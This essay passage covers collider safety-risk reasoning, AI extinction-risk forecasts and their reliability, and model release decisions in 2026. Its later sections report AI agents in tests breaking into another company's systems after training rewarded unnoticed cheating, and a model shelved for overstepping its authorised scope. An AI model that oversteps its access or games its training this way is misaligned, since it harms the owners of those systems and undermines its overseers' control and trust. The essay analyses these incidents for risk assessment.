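A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. The total is

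10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the physicists could reduce their one in a billion to one in a trillion without making much difference. The correction hardly matters when the claimed risk is large. A report that put the risk at 10% would still be about right.

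Ord and colleagues looked for error rates that could help estimate the chance of a flaw. Journals in a large database of biomedical research had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right. These are strange reference classes for theoretical physics, and Ord and colleagues allowed that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. But many flawed papers are never retracted.

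Physicists have also made serious mistakes about dangerous experiments. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The argument in the paper by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the yearly risk given in the paper.

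### The number with no class behind it

P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate and has the most influence on the total risk. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000 if P(X | ¬A) is one in ten, but only 2 in a billion if it is one in a million.

The natural reference class would be experiments whose safety arguments turned out to be flawed. Few are known, and the Earth survived all of them, but we could not have observed a case in which it didn't. One of them is RHIC, which had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety argument in 2005. They judged that the risk was still tiny.

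This case illustrates the best reason for choosing a low value for P(X | ¬A). A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and if it fails, people still have whatever else they know. For strangelets, that includes separate reasons to doubt that they are stable, that they have a negative charge and that a collider could make them. Ord and colleagues replied that anyone who wants to use a very low number must argue for it. Suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in exchange for the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought the risk could be that low but that nobody had shown it, so the report should not settle the question.

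*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger launch with the development of AI, defends the use of such numbers. It argues that risk management commonly relies on rough and contested expert judgements, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is just one of the options. This is true, but two physicists whose estimates of P(X | ¬A) differ by a factor of a thousand still have no count that could settle the matter. They could, however, look for further safety arguments before switching on the machine.

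Two safety arguments rarely fail together if their flaws are independent. The LHC review is stronger for having a second argument, based on evidence from dense stars, which is needed only if the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong. But arguments about the same black holes share some physics, so one error could undermine several of them.

Some critics of the formula thought it would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that, without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil seems no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel. This is less clear for a collider, because its critics had described mechanisms by which switching it on could destroy the Earth, even if most physicists thought those mechanisms contradicted well-tested theory.

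### Why the Earth's survival is weak evidence

The gap in RHIC's safety argument was in what it inferred from our survival. Jaffe and colleagues, following Hut and Rees, treated our existence as evidence that natural collisions had never triggered the decay of empty space nearby. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers always find that their own planet has survived. We would see an intact Earth whether such catastrophes were rare or we had been lucky to escape common ones, so seeing one does little to favour either possibility. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) adds that we could expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow but could never find traces of one from yesterday, because we would not be here to find them.

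One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter, and that many stars are over 10 billion years old. This remedy doesn't work for the decay of empty space, because a region of destruction spreading at the speed of light would reach us as soon as we could see it.

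For that case, they used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, once every τ years on average in any one region. The chance that a region is still intact after t years is e^(−t/τ). If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form, the formation dates that observers find are distributed in proportion to

f(t) · e^(−t/τ).

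If τ were a billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as 9.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Using an estimate of f(t), Tegmark and Bostrom found that if τ were 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to trigger a disaster, so they calculated that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year.

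Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's formation date is not evidence about dangers that arise only after it forms. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate, early and late planets are equally likely to survive the first few billion years after they form. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only for events that also prevent later planets from forming. The decay of empty space would do that, but a passing strangelet would not, so the safety case for strangelets still depends on evidence from the other planets and old stars. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000, which falls to 10 under the most cautious assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues.

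### How small a risk is small enough

Even if everyone agreed on an upper limit on the risk, someone would still have to decide whether it was low enough. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that nobody seemed to have examined this question seriously. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up.

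The first version of the RHIC review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent criticised this, the revised version omitted the phrase and said that it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

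His own test was to ask whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly at the limit. The main limit of Dar and colleagues, multiplied by the world's population at the time, gives

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

Kent stressed that this was not an estimate, since the true risk could well be zero. But the government would not have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. This argument applies even though the collider would kill either nobody or everybody, because it relies only on the premises that society should not prefer a gamble to its average result and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one.

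Kent then compared colliders with nuclear waste. British guidelines aimed for a risk below one in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling up from a typical five deaths to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations as well lowers his rough figure to 10⁻²². By the formula of Ord and colleagues, an argument with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw could meet the 10⁻¹⁵ limit only if the risk given a flaw were below 10⁻¹².

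According to Kent, Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the global population. A more substantial reply was that Kent had ignored the benefits, since the probability that a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. Kent partly agreed, but pointed out that this would justify the risk rather than show that it was negligible, and that the laboratories had not argued this.

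Another reply was that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. His criticisms show that RHIC's defenders had claimed more than the cosmic-ray limits could support. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) emphasises that these criticisms do not show that RHIC was dangerous.

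### The lawsuits and the record since

Opponents of the LHC also went to court, but Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, found that no lawsuit had led to a ruling on whether the collider was safe. In 2008, a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a request to stop the LHC in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* because the court lacked jurisdiction. CERN also has legal immunity in its host countries.

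Johnson thought that a court with jurisdiction would struggle because the usual test for an injunction breaks down when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. He also thought every potential expert would have a stake in the outcome, either in a scientific career or in staying alive. He proposed that judges could instead examine how the safety assessment was produced, including how sound its theory was, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, and whether the assessors might be biased. A judge could investigate some of these questions without settling the physics, and the answers bear on P(¬A), the chance that the argument is flawed.

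RHIC and the LHC have since run for many years without destroying the Earth. This is evidence against the view that disaster was likely within a few years, although nobody would have survived to observe a disaster. It is almost no help in estimating the smaller risks in dispute, because a safe record is nearly certain whether the total risk is one in a billion or one in a million.

The measurements at RHIC are better evidence. Its detectors recorded particles in the proportions that physicists expect from an extremely hot furnace, and found no strangelets. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted the same model as collisions between gold nuclei. This supports using iron on the Moon to represent gold in the collider. Observer selection does not weaken these results, because the physicists could have seen something different and survived to report it. Ellis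 and colleagues used these results in the case for the LHC, and expected its first thousand collisions between heavy nuclei to test the model again, although that test required switching on the machine.

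## Forecasts of human extinction from AI

The physicists who assessed colliders could count natural collisions and reason from well-tested theory. People who estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity have no comparable count or theory, but many give a number anyway. AI researchers call this probability "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

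Part of the disagreement is about what "doom" means. As Axios points out, some people mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

### What each number refers to

Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend. On 9 September 2026, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the probability of this within the next decade was more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This was his own view, not Anthropic's. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he later called the risk from current models low, so his estimate is mainly about systems that do not exist yet.

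Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less specific. Asked for his p(doom) in a September 2025 interview, he said he hated the term and that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, later cited the interview for an estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which gives that reading some support. But things could go really badly without everyone dying, and he gave no time frame in the answer Axios quoted.

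Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has given similar numbers for different events. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that a BBC interviewer asked him whether he put the chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within ten years, above 10%. He replied that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but that nobody really knows how to estimate it. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he gives a 10–20% chance of "catastrophic harm" and calls the figure a gut feeling. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Guardian*, gives the same range as the probability of human extinction in the coming decades.

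The Forecasting Research Institute asked more exact questions when it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting on questions that have since been settled. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI-related catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With more than 8 billion people alive, that is over 800 million deaths, which is still far from extinction.

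In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models each estimate the probability of a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population, with AI as the proximate cause, and AIRO takes the median. The table includes the forecasts of 10 September.

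| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, to the BBC | AI kills all humans | Potentially within ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| AIRO, median model | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
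| Panel, median expert | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Panel, median expert | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |

The same experts gave 2% for one kind of disaster and 62% for another, so a headline that reports only "the risk from AI" could use either figure. In another survey, which the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. But a catastrophe in that survey could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

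Some of the forecasts conflict. An event that kills everyone also kills 10% of people, so a person's probability of extinction cannot be higher than their probability of the smaller disaster over the same period, although a very slow extinction might fall outside the panel's five-year limit. Hubinger should therefore give the panel's catastrophe a probability of more than 10% by 2036, and at least as much by 2050. The median expert gave 2% by 2050, less than a fifth of that. Amodei's 25% need not conflict with the panel's forecast, because it may include outcomes that kill few people.

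AIRO's median forecast for 2050 is three times the panel's. The forecasts from its four models ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All four models come from these two companies, so the median has less support than four independent forecasts would give it.

### No class and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a good reason for any of these probability estimates. A forecaster can convince a sceptic by counting similar cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three methods fail for extinction from AI.

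People have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by counting extinctions of other species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether companies will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

For the second, they compare AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency changes with energy, so they can estimate how often a much larger asteroid will hit. They can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust such an impact would throw up and whether farming would collapse. AI forecasters have tried to deduce how much computing power a human-like system would need by comparing it with the brain. This comparison is less reliable than the physics of asteroids,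 and it gives no estimate of whether people would lose control of the system.

Forecasts of human extinction from AI rest on the forecaster's own judgement. Hadshar describes a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent five months discussing the risks of human extinction and trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the published graph. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The estimates are now four years old, but the lack of agreement supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the forecasters had little evidence to go on.

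Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed the study of superforecasters and helped to organise the tournament, replies that forecasters can use several reference classes for an event without precedent. For example, no country had ever left the euro when people asked in 2015 whether Greece would. Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit as a case of failed negotiations, of states withdrawing from international agreements, or of forced currency conversions. Each class is imperfect, but a forecaster who starts from several is less likely to give too much weight to the details of the case.

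Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so they cannot reject this method entirely. It works better for Greece because many political questions get answers within a year or two, so forecasters can learn which classes give good results. Nobody has learned this way whether the extinction of other species is a good guide to AI.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff applied several reference classes to AI and got prior probabilities, or estimates made before considering evidence specific to AI, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest is about 1,700 times the lowest. The directors in the earlier example should release their model only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,001, so they would release it under the lowest estimate and hold it back under the highest.

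Averaging the lowest and highest priors does not give the directors a single answer, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average is about 8%, and the geometric mean, which the *Reactor Safety Study* used for its control rods, is about 0.4%. Evidence specific to AI does not necessarily narrow the range either. If it favoured catastrophe by 10 to 1, the lowest prior would rise to about 0.1% and the highest to about 67%.

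The range is still useful when every probability in it favours the same choice. Suppose a successful release is worth 1 unit, and a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 1,000 units. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.05 units if the risk is 1 in 10,000, and about 83 units if it is 1 in 6. A safeguard that costs less than 0.05 units is therefore worth having whichever class is right, but whether one that costs 1 unit is worth having depends on the class. This reasoning assumes that the true probability lies within the range, which the rodeo example showed is not guaranteed when a case belongs to several classes at once.

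### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Skill at forecasting one kind of question need not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor ask us to imagine someone who has called many elections correctly and now announces that aliens will land within a year. That record would not make us believe the announcement. But AIRO relies partly on the idea that a forecaster with an excellent record may deserve trust without giving reasons. The institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability.

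They also argue that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of overestimating small risks. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. How many forecasts would it take to show that F is the better forecaster?

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an event has a true probability p below G's minimum, ε, then F's expected advantage on it is

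p · ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Only 1% of the events have a true probability below G's minimum, and F's average advantage on those is about ε/4. Over all the events, the average advantage is therefore about ε²/4, or 0.000025 when ε is 0.01.

Luck makes a much larger difference. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of each forecaster's score at about 0.1 per event, so after N events the average score varies by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only when this variation is much smaller than ε², so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. These figures are rough. A fuller calculation for the logarithmic score gives a variance of 0.25, and about two billion forecasts from each person for a 95% chance that F scores better.

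The numbers are so large because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different events, so luck affects each score separately. If both forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels, so about 110,000 shared forecasts are enough. If someone picks out events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. Even fewer are needed when the true probabilities are closer to one in a million, because if 300 such events in a row fail to happen, that favours F over G by 20 to 1.

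An insurer or an airline regulator could detect a systematic exaggeration of small risks, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it "empirically undetectable". They are right about extinction from AI, but mainly because it has no reference class, so there are no 300 comparable events on which to test anyone's forecasts.

They suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rules may also raise the estimates. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so it is safer to choose a figure from the upper part of one's range.

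This last point is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean, 0.37%, rather than the middle value, 0.1%. The mean is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so it does not exaggerate the risk for the directors' purposes.

A reader of the essay raised a more general difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how they can know which policies would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. They partly answer this by preferring policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The reader replied that policies should also be good if the risk is high.

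### What a safe decade would show

Time might settle the dispute if no count or record can, but only slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% per decade and another puts it at 10%. As with the two advisers in the first section, one safe period favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 periods, which here means 320 years. Someone who initially found the two forecasters equally credible would put the risk for the first decade at 5.5% and, after surviving it, the risk for the next at 5.3%.

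Survival is a better test of extreme estimates than of moderate ones. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% had been for a single decade, a safe decade would favour the 1% forecaster over him by 9,900 to 1. But Axios gives no deadline for his figure, so he can always reply that doom is still to come.

These sums are also valid only if the risk is the same in every decade. Most people who worry about AI expect the risk to grow as models become more capable, and AIRO's forecasts follow this pattern, with 0.01% for the first twelve months but 12.3% by 2100. Everyone therefore considers a safe 2027 almost certain. As with the colliders, nobody would survive to record an extinction.

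### "Non-canonical" probabilities

In February 2026, the online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argued that the problem goes beyond a shortage of data. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value for it from the available evidence. The probability of a giant asteroid impact is canonical because new measurements of orbits move everyone towards the same narrow estimate. The essay argues that the probability of doom from AI is not canonical, and that a precise figure for it mostly reflects the framework someone chose.

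The essay illustrates this with two analogies for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. Nick Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. Both analogies are consistent with everything that has happened so far.

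By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each framework. If the history of AI up to today is equally probable under both frameworks, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The essay calls this "evidential screening".

The conclusion then depends entirely on the starting odds, which the essay derives from algorithmic information theory. This theory halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit, or binary digit, needed to write it down. But the number of bits depends on the language used. An account of an AI that deceives its makers may be short in a language with ready-made words for deception by machines and long in a language built around medical risk and life expectancy.

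One might hope to escape by averaging over many hypotheses. Suppose that one group of hypotheses gives doom a probability of 50%, another group gives it 1%, and w is the weight on the first group. The overall probability is

P = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 1%.

The average depends almost entirely on the choice of language. If the first group is 10 bits shorter in one language, w is 1,024/1,025 and P is almost 50%. If it is 10 bits longer in another, w is 1/1,025 and P is just over 1%.

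The essay separately objects to defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some people do. Someone would have to watch forever to confirm that a loss is permanent, so any rule that classifies futures after a finite time will get some of them wrong. This is a good objection to that definition, but it does not apply to the table's questions about deaths. Investigators could check whether 10% of the world's population died within five years, though they might argue about whether AI was the cause.

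The argument about evidence is harder to dismiss, but the essay overstates it. The essay says that even a thousand years of safe data would never outweigh the starting odds. This is true only if the frameworks give no timeframe for extinction. If one framework puts the risk at 1% per decade and the other at 10%, a thousand years without extinction would favour the lower estimate by nearly 14,000 to 1.

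The 10 bits in the example are also invented, and nobody has measured how much two people's ways of thinking about AI really differ. If the difference were one bit each way, w would be 2/3 or 1/3, and the two estimates would be about 34% and 17%, which is a much smaller disagreement than the essay suggests. The main question is whether anything short of the catastrophe is more likely under one framework than under the other.

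### Do smaller incidents help?

According to the essay, the two sides are likely to read such events in opposite ways, so each new event could drive their estimates further apart. In its example, a company's new model finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who fears losing control of AI sees abilities growing faster than safeguards and raises their estimate. Someone with the surgical picture may see a warning that will make governments act in time, and lower theirs.

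In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton called the agents' abilities "a stark warning". According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax (*Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*), he also compared the incident to the accident at Three Mile Island.

An autumn 2026 Breakthrough Journal article by two self-described long-standing supporters of technological progress attributes the incident to bad training and containment, not to machines with aims of their own. On this reading, the agents repeated what had worked before, because training had rewarded them for cheating that nobody noticed. The testers had also given them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, switched off the usual safeguards and put them in a poorly secured test environment.

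This disagreement differs slightly from the one the essay predicts. The Breakthrough Journal does not treat the incident as a reason to worry less. It accepts that such tools can do terrible damage, and denies only that the incident is much evidence about extinction. The institute's expert panel fits the essay's prediction more closely. Some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed 10% of the population, so a warning that raises one person's estimate could lower theirs.

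Whether the incident favours either reading depends on how strongly each side expected it. Suppose that, before July, someone who believes agents will develop their own aims would have given such a break-in a 60% probability, and someone who blames training and containment would have given it 50%. The incident then favours the first view by only 1.2 to 1, which is only slightly more than a safe decade favours the 1% forecaster. If the second person would have given it 10%, the ratio is 6 to 1. After the event, both can easily feel that they expected it all along.

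They could avoid this by stating their expectations before the next one. If the Breakthrough Journal is right, break-ins should become rare once companies stop rewarding cheating and secure their tests. If break-ins continue at the same rate despite those changes, that explanation becomes less plausible. Hinton has already made a prediction that people can check, telling the *Guardian* to expect an event on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2026 or in 2027, such as an AI attack that causes a huge power failure or paralyses the financial system for a week.

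The panel expects serious harm to take longer. Its median forecasts imply a probability of roughly one in six that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. This is not identical to the kind of disaster Hinton describes, but if one of that kind happened in 2027, it would be evidence in his favour.

It would still be weak evidence about extinction. Harford, an economist who writes for the *Financial Times*, sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, which people can observe and which "might well tell us something about larger risks". Small asteroid impacts are evidence about large ones because the relationship between size and frequency is known. Nobody has established such a relationship for AI, and there may not be a single one. A bank failure caused by a faulty trading program and a takeover by a superintelligent system may have little in common.

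The essay is therefore wrong that evidence short of a catastrophe can never distinguish between the frameworks. But neither side has yet made enough predictions in advance for the incidents of 2026 to do so.

### What the forecasts are for

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has objected to Hinton's figure, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton largely agrees. According to 凤凰网, he explained that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said people would not get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

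Huang's estimate of a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 is no better founded than Hinton's. The two estimates also conflict less than they appear to. AIRO's estimate of 0.47% by 2030 is close to Huang's, and its estimate of 12.3% by 2100 is within Hinton's range. However, AIRO's estimates are for a less severe event than either man described.

A percentage can fail to convey how serious a risk is, because the same number can alarm one listener and reassure another. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve the word "optimist" for figures about a thousand times lower.

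Professional forecasters have a better defence of their numbers, as a record of where people disagree and how their views change. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who worked on the 2022 tournament, compares such surveys with those that have asked economists about inflation and growth since the 1960s. He thinks that if people are going to keep arguing about extinction, it is useful to track their beliefs about the risk and about which policies would reduce it. The comparison is only partly fair, because we can eventually check economists' inflation forecasts against the actual rate.

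Conditional forecasts are more informative. The panel's median expert gave a 1% probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. When AIRO asked each model to suppose that the leading AI system six months later would be more capable than forecast, at the 75th percentile of that model's own predictions, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. These answers show that the forecasters' opinions depend heavily on the speed of progress, which people can observe, though they don't show that 5% is correct.

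Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions systematically with what it calls conditional trees. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2%, and would put it at 5% if AI agents caused a major disaster by 2030 and at 1% if they did not. For these figures to be consistent, the forecaster must give the disaster a probability of 25%, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. A second forecaster might put the risk at 2% whether or not the disaster happens. Both give the same overall risk, but only the first has named an event that would change their estimate. Asking for conditional forecasts is also the best available answer to the essay on non-canonical probabilities, because it commits people to an interpretation before the evidence arrives.

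Harford doubts that most exchanges of p(doom) work like this. He suspects the ritual may help people avoid serious conversations about regulation and defence against foreseeable harms. Even an accurate forecast may leave out what matters. He recalls a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether laptops and game consoles would supply it.

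The Breakthrough Journal similarly argues for examining the routes to a disaster rather than its overall probability. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to rule out ways in which AI could cause extinction. It ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but found extinction by greenhouse gases plausible if an AI could secretly produce extremely potent ones on a vast scale. The Breakthrough Journal questions why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also build more warheads. An overall percentage would hide this objection, as well as the journal's further point that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if many people survived it.

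Studying the routes cannot account for a disaster that nobody has imagined, as the reactor engineers found. That is one reason to keep an overall estimate as well, even a very uncertain one.

The larger difficulty for a company with a model to release is that none of these figures is the probability of catastrophe given that release. Suppose the directors put the risk of catastrophe over the next decade at 10%, and expect companies to release 1,000 powerful models in that time. If each release adds the same risk, it adds about 1 in 10,000, well below the directors' limit of 1 in 1,001. If one release accounts for most of the 10%, that release's risk is far above the limit. The directors have to examine the model itself to find out which kind of release theirs is.

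## Releasing a frontier AI model: test results and safety cases

In September 2026, two companies examined their new models and made opposite decisions about release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developers intended) as "low". On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of that story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

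If that account is right, OpenAI could decide without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because it had already seen the fault. If a model oversteps its instructions in 5 of 100 test runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate in such runs is roughly 2% to 11%. A company may think even 2% is too high for a product that millions of people use. Anthropic needed evidence that is harder to get, because to justify a release, a company must also argue that the model has no catastrophic fault that the tests missed.

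Earlier that month, on 3 September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its dangerous cyber abilities, after strengthening protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

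### What "low" meant

Anthropic's published evidence for Opus 5.5 mostly compares it with other models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it got the best scores of any model so far on the company's main alignment test, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. But when Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Such comparisons can show that a model is safer than its predecessors in most respects, but not how much risk remains.

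Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which describes how the company tested the model, gives the rating without a percentage in its executive summary. The rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August about models that existed by 15 July, so Anthropic was applying a judgement about earlier models to Opus 5.5. It had done something similar in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. The reference class in both cases is Anthropic's own recent models. Whether the new model belongs in that class depends on how much similar test scores reveal about behaviour outside the tests.

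In a trial report for Anthropic on the models of summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, after several of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic said the change reflected its increased uncertainty after those incidents, but accepted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

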